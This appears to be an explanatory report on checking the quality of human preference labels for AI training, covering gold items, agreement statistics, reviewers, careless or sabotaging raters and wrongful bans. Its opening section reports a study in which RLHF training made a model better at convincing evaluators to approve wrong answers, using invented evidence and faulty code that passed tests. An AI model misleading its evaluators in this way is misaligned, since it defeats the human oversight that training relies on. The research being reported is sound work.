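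| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of percentages uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training hardly improved the answers, but it made people more likely to approve them. In the first reading experiment, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

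Evaluators stayed engaged after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after its training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

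Even before training, evaluators got about 42% of the reading questions wrong, despite earning twice as much for a correct decision. The time limit is a likely reason. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators had time to look for the relevant part, but not to read the whole passage. Wen and colleagues had no group with more time or without a bonus, so their experiment can't show how much the time limit or the bonus changed accuracy.

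Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found serious problems with how the researchers trained the models. The reward models never saw the passages, and the chatbot saw only the beginning of each one. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the beginning didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The chatbot couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could earn a higher reward only by sounding convincing. Some of the programming problems were also truncated.

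The reviewers corrected these faults in the version that used general preferences. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. Wen's team told the reviewers that they had limited the information on purpose, to reflect realistic human evaluation, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentions this.

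The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it affects the results about the evaluators much less. They did judge those answers, and they approved many wrong ones even though they were experienced readers and programmers who were paid more for correct judgments. The reviewers did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often the same people would have approved wrong answers from the corrected model.

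A developer could test how much its time limit matters by giving randomly chosen groups of raters the same pairs with limits of, say, 5, 15 and 30 minutes, and comparing their choices with carefully checked answers. If accuracy stopped improving after 15 minutes, a longer limit would waste money. The developer should look at difficult pairs separately, because many easy ones could hide the effect.

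### When a shortcut pays

Even with a generous limit, a rater may still be able to earn more by hurrying. Take a rater who earns $20 an hour and could save ten minutes on a task by skimming it. If other paid tasks are available, those ten minutes are worth $3.33. Suppose the shortcut also carries a 1% chance of dismissal. It then makes financial sense when:

value of the time saved > chance of dismissal × value of the work the rater would lose

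The shortcut makes financial sense only if the rater expects to earn less than about $333 more from the project, which is a little under 17 hours of work. Its expected cost is $3 for a rater who expects another $300 of work, and $20 for one who expects $2,000.

This calculation assumes that the rater cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. Many people would do the job properly anyway, because they are honest or take pride in it. The calculation also assumes that the rater knows the chance of dismissal and keeps all earlier earnings if caught. A vendor that withheld $500 of unpaid earnings from dismissed raters would add $5 to the expected cost, but it would also seriously harm anyone it dismissed by mistake.

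Under plain hourly pay with no target, finishing early doesn't earn the rater extra money, though it may allow a ten-minute paid rest. The $3.33 is a real gain if the rater is paid per task, or would otherwise run past a cap and work the last ten minutes unpaid.

Future work is worth less to a rater when a project is unstable. After the number of workers on her project tripled, Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. At $20 an hour, a rater who expected only three more hours would have $60 to lose, and a 1% risk of losing it would cost her 60 cents on average. A rater who expected 20 hours a week for the next five weeks would have $2,000 to lose. Steady work can therefore encourage raters to take care without raising the hourly rate.

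How much a pay rise discourages shortcuts depends on what the rater could earn elsewhere. Suppose a rater expects 100 more hours at $20 but could immediately find other work at $18. Dismissal would cost the rater $200, rather than the $2,000 it would cost with no other work available. A 1% chance of dismissal would then have an expected cost of $2, so a shortcut that saves ten minutes, worth $3.33, would be worth taking. If the vendor raised the rate to $30, the ten minutes would be worth $5, but dismissal would cost $1,200. A 1% chance of it would have an expected cost of $12, so the shortcut would no longer be worth taking. Most of this effect would disappear if every other vendor raised its rates by the same amount.

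The vendor could also try to catch more shortcuts, but the deterrent depends on how much a shortcut adds to the rater's risk of dismissal. If skimming carries a 1% risk per task and careful work carries none, a rater with $2,000 of future work loses an expected $20 by skimming and is better off being careful. If careful work also carries a 0.9% risk, skimming adds only 0.1 percentage points, or $2 in expected losses, and is worthwhile again.

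Some raters seem to lose work for no good reason. In the union survey, 31% of respondents said their employer had suspended them at some point. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for an unexplained breach of the community guidelines, until a manager who knew the worker's record had the decision reversed. The worker concluded that an automatic system had flagged the breach and nobody had looked into it. Reducing mistaken suspensions would give raters more reason to be careful, even if the vendor caught no more shortcuts.

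## Checking raters with known answers, repeated labels and reviewers

To reward accurate raters and dismiss careless ones, a vendor first has to tell them apart. It can mix gold items, whose answers it already knows, into the raters' work, ask for a second label on the same pair, or have a reviewer check the work. All of these checks take time and money, and they sometimes miss a poor rater or lead the vendor to dismiss a good one.

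### Gold items at 5,000 labels an hour

Scale AI faced an unusually hard version of this problem in 2019, when it supplied raters for OpenAI's early preference experiments. The raters picked the most positive or most descriptive of four continuations of a passage, or the best of four summaries. Scale AI explains in a blog post that OpenAI wanted to train its model while the labels were still coming in. The model wrote text, raters judged it, and the model learned from their choices before writing more. To keep this going for days, OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes.

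Scale normally sent each task to several people, which reduced mistakes and let it grade each person against the final answer. It also held finished batches for a while so it could relabel the work of anyone who turned out to be unreliable. It could do neither here, because it had to return each label as soon as one person had given it.

That left gold items. Scale's staff usually made these by hand, but OpenAI kept starting new experiments, and few of its tasks had an obvious answer. Scale therefore automated the process:

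1. It took a small sample of tasks from each new project and gave every task to several of its most trusted raters.
2. If almost all of them chose the same answer, the task became a gold item with that answer.
3. Once it had enough gold items, Scale opened the project to its wider workforce and hid them among the real tasks.
4. It kept track of each rater's score on the gold items, and sent OpenAI labels only from raters who met its threshold.

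At first, Scale gave every rater gold items (tasks with known answers) at the same rate, so it was slow to notice when someone's work got worse. It then changed the system to give a rater more gold items as soon as their work seemed to be slipping.

Another weakness of the gold items, which Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge, is that raters could have told them from the real tasks. Scale had made the gold items from the original model's writing, and the model changed as it trained. A rater who spotted the difference could have taken care over the gold items and rushed everything else.

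Scale also couldn't take back labels it had already sent. By the time it identified a poor rater, OpenAI might have trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They decided to collect future labels in batches, which would leave more time for checks.

### When a shortcut passes the test

An audit by Scale during the descriptive writing project found that quality had dropped, and raters were also spending less time on each task. The most descriptive of the four continuations was usually the longest, so raters could pass the gold items by choosing the longest without reading any of them. Scale says this paid raters far more than doing the task honestly.

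Scale didn't publish its threshold or say how often the longest answer was right. Suppose, for illustration, that raters must get 75% of gold items right to stay on the project, and that the longest answer is correct on 80 of 100 items. A rater who always picks the longest answer scores 80% and passes, only five points below a careful rater who gets 85% right.

Scale solved this by adding gold items on which the longest answer was wrong and giving them more weight. In the example, if each of the 20 exceptions counted four times, together they would count for 80 points, the same as the other 80 items. A rater who always chose the longest answer would then score 80 points out of 160, or 50%, and fail. A careful rater who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of item would still score 85%.

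The vendor could also report accuracy separately for ordinary items and exceptions. The rater taking the shortcut would get 100% on the ordinary items and 0% on the exceptions. Even a few exceptions would be enough to raise suspicion, because a rater who gets 80% of them right would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts.

Both methods depend on knowing which shortcut to look for. OpenAI's researchers suspected that some raters judged summaries mainly by checking whether sentences were copied from the original text, since copied sentences are usually accurate. Nobody caught this during the project. The trained model copied most of its sentences, and raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time.

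A vendor can look for some of these problems before the work starts by calculating what simple rules would score on the gold items. Examples are choosing the longest answer, the first one or the one with the most bullet points. If a rule passes, the set needs more items where that rule picks the wrong answer.

### How long it takes to catch a weak rater

Even a well-designed set of gold items takes time to reveal a weak rater, because luck matters here as much as in a short screening test. Suppose a vendor is happy with raters who get 80% of gold items right, but wants to catch those whose true accuracy is only 65%. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging an 80% rater by mistake, and wants an 80% chance of catching a 65% rater. The number of gold items it needs is roughly:

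n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of catching the weak rater. The vendor would flag anyone who got 35 or fewer of the 50 items right.

If 5% of tasks are gold items, a rater has to complete 1,000 tasks to see 50 of them. At five minutes a task, that takes 83 hours, or just over two weeks of full-time work. By then the weak rater will have labeled 950 real tasks and made about 330 mistakes, if the real tasks are as hard as the gold items. A rater with 80% accuracy would have made 190.

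The table gives the same calculation for other weak raters.

| Weak rater's true accuracy | Gold items needed | Tasks if 5% are gold | Tasks if 20% are gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two answers) | 13 | 260 | 65 |
| 65% | 50 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 70% | 109 | 2,200 | 550 |
| 75% | 420 | 8,400 | 2,100 |

A vendor can catch a rater who is guessing within a few days, but a rater just below the required standard could finish the whole project before being caught. Scale found that serving more gold items speeds up detection, but the vendor pays for each one without getting a new label. Ziegler and colleagues say that on a short training run, the gold items and the discarded labels from poor raters could easily outnumber the labels they used.

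The test also produces false alarms. If 900 of a vendor's 1,000 raters are 80% accurate and the other 100 are 65% accurate, the test will flag about 45 good raters and 80 weak ones, so good raters will make up more than a third of those flagged. If the vendor runs a new test every month, a good rater has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year.

Dismissing people automatically based on such a test would be unfair to many good raters. Scale's staff audited the work of people who scored close to the threshold, which helped the company find good raters it had removed and poor ones it had kept.

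### Easy questions and honest dissent

Scale's gold items were easier than the real tasks because a task qualified only if trusted raters almost all agreed on it. Scale acknowledged that this made the set unrepresentative, but accepted it because it wanted to remove malicious or unqualified raters while leaving the others free to express a preference. A high score therefore showed that a rater was paying attention and understood the task, but not how well they judged close pairs.

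Including close pairs would create a different problem, because a vendor can't learn anything from a rater's choice when careful people split evenly between the two answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold items that have nearly certain answers but look like ordinary tasks. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred, chosen from the pairs where a reward model's confidence is highest. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

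They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, comparing gold items chosen this way with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The hidden gold items were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones.

But letting a reward model choose the gold items could preserve its mistakes. If it has learned from earlier raters to score long answers higher, it may select, with high confidence, pairs in which a long but worse answer is marked as better. New raters would then have to repeat the error to keep their jobs. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts check the model's selection, which should catch some of these items.

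A fixed pass mark also gives raters little reason to exceed it. In the same researchers' mathematical model, a rater weighs a bonus for passing against the effort of careful work. With more gold items, luck matters less, so the rater can more safely aim for a score just above the cutoff. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in a similar model with many checks, pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus. Both results come from models rather than observations of real raters under such contracts.

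When consensus sets the known answers, raters can also be marked wrong for an honest disagreement. In Homan and colleagues' study, 70% of Black raters called the "lynching tree" reply unsafe, compared with only 36% of White raters. Suppose a vendor asked five White raters drawn from a group with that split, and used the item as a test question if at least four agreed. There is a 41% chance that "safe" would become the official answer, and most Black raters would then be marked wrong.

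A rater wouldn't lose their job over one such item, but could over several. If a fifth of the gold items were like this, a rater who missed all of them and got 90% of the rest right would score 72% and fail a 75% threshold.

A developer can reduce this risk by using gold items only when it could explain to the rater why the other answer is wrong, for instance because that answer exceeds a word limit or gives an incorrect date. It should also recheck items that many otherwise reliable raters miss, since the official answer may be wrong.

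### How often raters agree

A vendor without gold items can still give several raters the same task and see how often they agree. For 5% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, five different raters each gave an answer. Two of the researchers later labelled 100 of these tasks from each of two projects. The table shows how often two people chose the same answer out of four.

| Who is being compared | Positive sentiment | Summaries of Reddit posts |
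|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two Scale raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a Scale rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the appendix to the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The main text instead gives 38% and 46% for agreement between the researchers and Scale's raters. The appendix is more likely to be right because it is more detailed, but the gap between raters and researchers is large in both.

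On the summaries, Scale's raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The samples were small, but we would expect this pattern if many raters shared a habit that the researchers didn't have, such as rewarding copied sentences.

The percentages are hard to compare with results from other tasks, because two people choosing between two answers will agree half the time by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this:

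κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the four answers appear in random order, chance agreement is 25%. The researchers' 62% agreement then gives a kappa of (0.62 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.49. The 44% agreement between researchers and raters gives a kappa of 0.25.

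Two tasks with the same percent agreement can have very different kappas, because kappa adjusts for how often raters would agree by chance. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 84. Each picks the left answer half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.68. The same raters then check 100 answers for harmful content. Each flags ten, but only two of the answers they flag are the same. They again agree on 84 answers, the two that both flagged and the 82 that neither did. But two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is only 0.11.

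Preference labels tend to fall short of the kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 that researchers often treat as good enough. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from the preference data that Anthropic published in 2022. Two people judged each pair after an hour of training, with instructions that the researchers deliberately kept general. The two gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs, counting "no preference" as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 19%. Kappa was 0.40, with partial credit when only one had no preference.

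When the researchers dropped the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreements, kappa rose to 0.64, which they took as a sign that the remaining labels were high quality. But removing the worst disagreements raises agreement in any dataset, even if the remaining labels are wrong.

The students also scored every answer separately from 1 to 5. Few pairs produced wide disagreement in both formats, so a vendor should test its gold items in the format that raters will see. The preferences implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choices on only 60% of the pairs, hardly more often than two different students agreed.

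A vendor can use repeated items to measure this kind of inconsistency. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that comparing raters with themselves avoids penalising unusual but sincere preferences. But the results can be ambiguous. A rater who guesses on 20% of tasks and is fully consistent on the rest will repeat the same choice 90% of the time, and so will a careful rater who changes their mind on one pair in ten.

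High agreement between different people can be misleading too. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, asked pairs of researchers to score chatbot replies for qualities such as appropriateness. Two of the pairs kept rescoring the same replies and discussing their differences until their average kappa reached 0.7. But people in different pairs agreed less, because each pair had worked out its own rules for borderline cases. A vendor that trains its raters until they agree still has to check that they have learned the developer's rules and not invented their own.

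OpenAI supervised its raters much more closely in its next project on summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes training sessions in which raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to find and discuss disagreements. They paid raters by the hour. Most batches also included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary, so the researchers could detect drift in raters' standards from changes in how often one kind won.

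On one set of two-way comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for Scale's raters the year before. Some of the improvement may come from the task, because the researchers left out ties and asked raters to choose between two summaries instead of four.

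### Combining several labels

A developer with more than one label for a pair can combine them by majority vote. In OpenAI's 2020 project, single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched 77% of the time. If each rater had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every pair and made mistakes independently, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. But raters often made the same mistakes, and the researchers didn't always agree on the right answer.

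Three labels also cost three times as much as one. OpenAI usually bought a single label per pair to cover more pairs. It found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve its reward model. Even a fairly unreliable label contains some information, and the team had already dismissed its worst raters.

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, without needing gold items. It first treats the majority's choices as correct and estimates each rater's accuracy from them. It then calculates how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated accuracy, and uses these probabilities to estimate every rater's accuracy again. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

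Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label several thousand pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Chloe are each right 60% of the time, but the vendor doesn't know this. If the vendor compares their labels with the majority's, Ana appears to be 82% accurate and the others 76%. But Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while they agree with each other on only 52%, barely more than chance. The method gradually adjusts its accuracy estimates to fit these agreement rates, and they settle at 90%, 60% and 60%.

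Now take a pair on which Ana chooses answer A and the other two choose B. If both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds in favour of A are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being right, although A lost the vote. Across all pairs, the majority is right 79% of the time and the weighted method 90%. The full version also estimates separate error rates for each answer, so it can detect a rater who favours the answer on the left.

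The method assumes that every pair has one correct label and that raters make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Chloe both always pick the longer answer, they will agree on every pair, and the method will give them high accuracy estimates and Ana a low one. It also can't estimate anyone's accuracy if each pair has only one label.

Cai and Li use a similar procedure for ChatGPT users, who each judge different prompts. It requires knowing how often the stronger of two models should win. Otherwise, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be judging carefully, if that model's response is better on 60% of the prompts, or guessing on 80% of them, if its response is always better.

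Few projects seem to use these probabilistic methods. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking. Most projects that combined labels took a majority vote, and only three reported using one of these methods. Vendors may use them more often than academics. Scale says it later added a statistical model to judge its raters.

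How many labels to collect per item depends on what they are for. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology of how best to divide a fixed number of ratings among items when testing models. Using many items with a few raters each was better for measuring how often a model matches the majority. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. The simulations were about testing models, so they don't show how many labels a reward model needs.

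### Who checks the reviewers?

A reviewer can consider things that an agreement rate leaves out, such as the rater's written reason. But reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a rater gets 90 of 100 labels right, and a reviewer who is also right 90% of the time can overturn any of them. The reviewer corrects nine of the ten mistakes but also overturns nine of the 90 correct labels, so 90 labels are still correct. The vendor has paid for a review that didn't improve accuracy, and half of the 18 rejections on the rater's record are unfair.

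Vendors can use reviewers more efficiently by sending them only the pairs on which two raters disagree. Labelbox, the company behind Alignerr, describes this arrangement in *Inside the data factory* (2024). Two people label the same task without seeing each other's work, software compares their labels, and an expert decides any disagreements.

Two raters who are each right on 80% of two-way choices, and make independent mistakes, will both be right on 64 of 100 pairs, both wrong on four and split on the other 32. A reviewer who is right on 90% of the split pairs brings the number of correct labels to about 93. A reviewer who is only as accurate as the raters brings it to about 90, the same as a majority vote of three such raters. The reviewer doesn't see the four pairs that both raters got wrong, because the raters agreed on them. If the raters rely on the same shortcut, there will be far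 more than four of these, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the pairs on which the raters agreed.

Labelbox also uses a language model to compare raters' explanations with expert-approved ones, and sends those that differ too much to a human reviewer. This can save reviewers time, but raters with good reasons that the experts didn't think of may have to defend them more often.

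Reviewing enough work to judge each rater fairly is expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would need to check to tell a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes guesses. On three of their four public datasets, the expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels, because so many pairs had no clear winner. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a vendor that checks weekly would need its experts to judge a few hundred pairs per rater. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

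Reviewers may also judge the same answer by different criteria. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because everything in it is true, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. The developer has to decide which reviewer applied its standard and tell both of them.

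Some projects ask raters to settle their differences themselves. A GlobalLogic worker who rated answers for Google told the Guardian, for an investigation into this work, about "consensus meetings" between raters who had scored the same case differently. In practice, the worker said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the investigation in full. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway a group's decision. Google said that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models.

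This is one worker's account, but any discussion between raters makes their agreement rate harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of summary comparisons when they worked separately, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion may have helped them notice mistakes, or one of them may have agreed without being persuaded. A vendor that allows such meetings should keep the original labels and ask anyone who changes an answer to explain why.

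Raters can also help catch a reviewer's mistakes if they can reply to the review. In a later OpenAI project, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second worker often gave detailed feedback on a task, and the first worker could respond. A rater who has noticed a wrong date in the better-written summary can then point it out before the reviewer's decision counts as an error on the rater's record.

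## Careless and deliberately wrong ratings

In 2019, Scale AI found through audits and extra gold items that some raters always chose the longest answer. A few years later, on Bulba Experts, a programme for Google, the company reportedly struggled to keep out people who submitted nonsense.

### The Bulba programme

Google wanted experts in various fields to help train its chatbot, first called Bard and later Gemini. Internal Scale documents from March 2023 to April 2024 describe contributors flooding the programme with "spam", meaning "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Sam Blum reported on the documents in Inc. in June 2025, and Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

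Scale's vetting seems to have failed at several points. Customers asked for people with particular degrees, but a former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. A former contributor said there was "no authentication at the beginning", according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a blog post that quotes Blum's article. Some people returned through a VPN after Scale caught them. The queue manager also recalled Scale's allocations team assigning "800 spammers" to the manager's team, which didn't have enough staff to track them down.

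Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This would also have excluded honest contributors, and anyone with a VPN or a rented account could still appear to be somewhere else.

Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, said the article was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Much of both accounts could be true. A company that was removing spam would produce documents about it, and Scale could have paid many spammers, as former contractors say it did, and still withheld their work from Google.

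Nobody outside the companies has established how much spam reached Google or was used in training. Inc. said only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data.

The documents are good evidence that Scale had a serious problem. The figure of 800 is much less reliable, because it comes from one person's memory and we don't know how anyone identified the spammers. The documents also describe faults in written work, which a reviewer can see. A careless choice between two answers looks the same as a careful one, so we can't learn much from this case about how many preference labels were bad.

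### Choosing at random or picking the worst

In September 2026, a contractor told 404 Media that when giving preference labels, they sometimes ignored the answers and chose at random, and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose. 404 Media reports that the contractor had worked for various AI companies, felt guilty about the work at first and wanted to sabotage the models' training. The contractor said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", but wasn't sure the bad ratings made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating the results.

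A rater who deliberately picks the worse of two answers is wrong almost every time, so they are easier to catch than one who guesses. On 20 gold items, a guesser would get two or fewer right only about once in 5,000 tests. A score that low suggests that the rater can recognise the better answer and is avoiding it, or has misread the scale.

Occasional sabotage is much harder to spot. If a rater who is normally right 90% of the time deliberately reverses one choice in five, their accuracy falls to 74%, and the vendor will probably conclude that they find the task difficult.

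The contractor's account is believable, but it doesn't show how often raters do this. Cox spoke to four contractors for the article, and people who talk to journalists aren't a random sample. Even if he had picked them at random from all raters in the industry, one saboteur among four would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 81% for the true rate.

### Careless work on Mechanical Turk

Researchers have better figures for Mechanical Turk, though they come from other kinds of work. *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”* describes a health survey in which 1,708 of 6,832 respondents, or 25%, claimed to have an illness that the researchers had invented. The researchers had admitted only people with a 95% success rate on 500 earlier tasks. Some respondents may have lied, and others may have ticked boxes without reading. The result shows that a good record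 on a platform is weak protection against false answers, though the share of careless raters at a vendor may not be 25%.

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Brexit Means Brexit*, even though their requirement was much stricter. They paid eight Mechanical Turk workers to label each of several thousand Reddit posts and comments as for Brexit, against it or neither. In their best test batch, 79.8% of labels matched the majority's choice, but this fell to 74.6% and 71.0% in the first two full batches.

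The researchers found that a few prolific workers were labelling without reading, either at random or by following a fixed pattern. All of them had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. The approval rate was a poor guide to quality because people who commission work on Mechanical Turk are often reluctant to reject it.

Rizoiu's team flagged workers who agreed with the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time, and had their items labelled again. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%. Replacing dissenters would have raised agreement even if they had been careful, but the researchers had also inspected the work and seen the careless patterns.

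Their rule would miss many careless workers. Someone choosing at random among three labels would match the majority about a third of the time and usually escape. Someone who always chose "neither" would match far more often, because that was the majority label for 78% of the final dataset. For later batches, the team admitted only workers who had given at least 20 labels and agreed with the majority at least half the time. This would exclude most people who chose at random but could still admit someone who always chose "neither".

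### Traces and innocent explanations

A vendor can look for other signs of carelessness, but each of them also has an honest explanation.

| Trace | Careless or dishonest cause | Honest cause | What the vendor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short times | Clicking without reading | An expert spots a decisive error at once | Times and accuracy of other experts on the same pairs |
| Nearly always choosing the same side | A fixed pattern that saves effort | The better answer usually appears on that side | The same pairs with the sides swapped |
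| Identical written reasons | Copying and pasting | The same fault keeps appearing in the answers | Whether the reason fits each pair |
| Failed gold items | Guessing | Outdated instructions, a wrong official answer or a subject the rater doesn't know | The rater's explanation and the item itself |
| Choices that run against everyone else's | Sabotage | A misread scale or a principled disagreement | Clear factual items and the rater's reasons |

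Studies disagree about how useful response times are for detecting careless raters. *Careless responding detection revisited* reports that response times separated careless from careful people very well in earlier experiments with questionnaires. Ye, Li and colleagues (2017) found them much less useful in *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data*, where Mechanical Turk workers recorded how images made them feel. The researchers identified about 200 workers with suspicious patterns of answers, but these workers did not necessarily work faster or complete fewer tasks than the rest.

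One likely reason is that workers usually needed only 5 to 20 seconds to label an image, so a careless worker couldn't save much time. A preference rater can save several minutes by not reading two long answers, so timing should be a better sign of carelessness in preference rating. But a fast rating can still be sound, for example when a pharmacist stops reading because the first line gives a lethal dose.

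Always choosing the same side is stronger evidence, provided the platform puts the answers in random order. A rater who favours neither side would choose the left answer in at least 40 of 50 comparisons only about once in 84,000 sets of that size. But this check won't catch the contractor who chose at random, because random choices fall about equally on both sides.

A vendor can look for careless or deliberately wrong ratings by comparing each rater's choices with the overall results. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests rating each item based on everyone's comparisons, then checking whether a rater tends to choose the higher-rated item. Someone choosing at random would show no such tendency, and a saboteur would tend to choose the lower-rated item. Someone who sincerely values a quality that most raters dislike would also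 tend to choose the lower-rated item.

Raters can fail gold items because they followed instructions. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that when Google told GlobalLogic's raters in late 2024 to stop skipping specialist prompts, it also told them to add a note saying they lacked knowledge of the subject. If a vendor ignores those notes, it can't tell an honest rater who fails five chemistry items from one who guessed.

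Inconsistent ratings don't prove carelessness either. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, and compared each person's scores for pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of it. Such inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks.

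A rater who sincerely disagrees with the others should still get clear factual items right, give reasons that fit the answers, and usually make the same choice when a pair reappears with its sides swapped. A rater who clicks at random will struggle with all three. A rater who is deliberately giving wrong ratings can easily repeat the same choice, but would have to either fail the factual items or start answering them honestly.

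Cox reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects have instructions to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue" when trying to catch raters who use AI. This advice makes sense for catching careless raters too.

### Why most of the people flagged may be honest

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag honest people if few raters cheat. Suppose 2% of a vendor's 1,000 raters are cheating, and a detector flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest raters. It flags 18 of the 20 cheats, but also 49 of the 980 honest raters. The chance that a flagged rater is cheating is:

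P(cheating, given a flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

The result depends heavily on how common cheating is, which the vendor usually doesn't know. The table uses the same detector and 1,000 raters.

| Share of raters who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest raters flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
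| 25% | 225 | 38 | 14% |

If a quarter of raters were cheating, as the Mechanical Turk health survey might suggest, most of the raters a detector flagged would be cheaters. On a carefully vetted project, where fewer raters cheat, the same detector could be wrong about most of the people it flagged. A manager who has just dealt with a lot of spam may trust it far too much on the next project.

A second check can help separate cheats from honest raters. If the vendor gives the 67 flagged raters another test with the same error rates, about 16 cheats and two honest raters will fail again. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If raters lose marks for speed on both, the pharmacist who works quickly will probably fail twice.

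Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a vendor's flags can become less accurate as it flags more people. Their method made separate estimates of how seriously each person answered and how often that person's serious answers matched other people's, so that unusual feelings wouldn't automatically count as carelessness. The researchers' own list of about 200 suspects included all of the 20 people the method ranked most suspicious and 38 of the top 40, but only about nine of the next 20. Some of the people not on the list may have been careless in ways that the researchers' inspection couldn't reveal.

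### What wrong accusations cost

Business Insider reported that one of Scale AI's public Google Docs listed nearly 1,000 contractors who had been "mistakenly banned". The documents, which Ticong also describes, included spreadsheets of workers' personal email addresses with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "move all cheating taskers".

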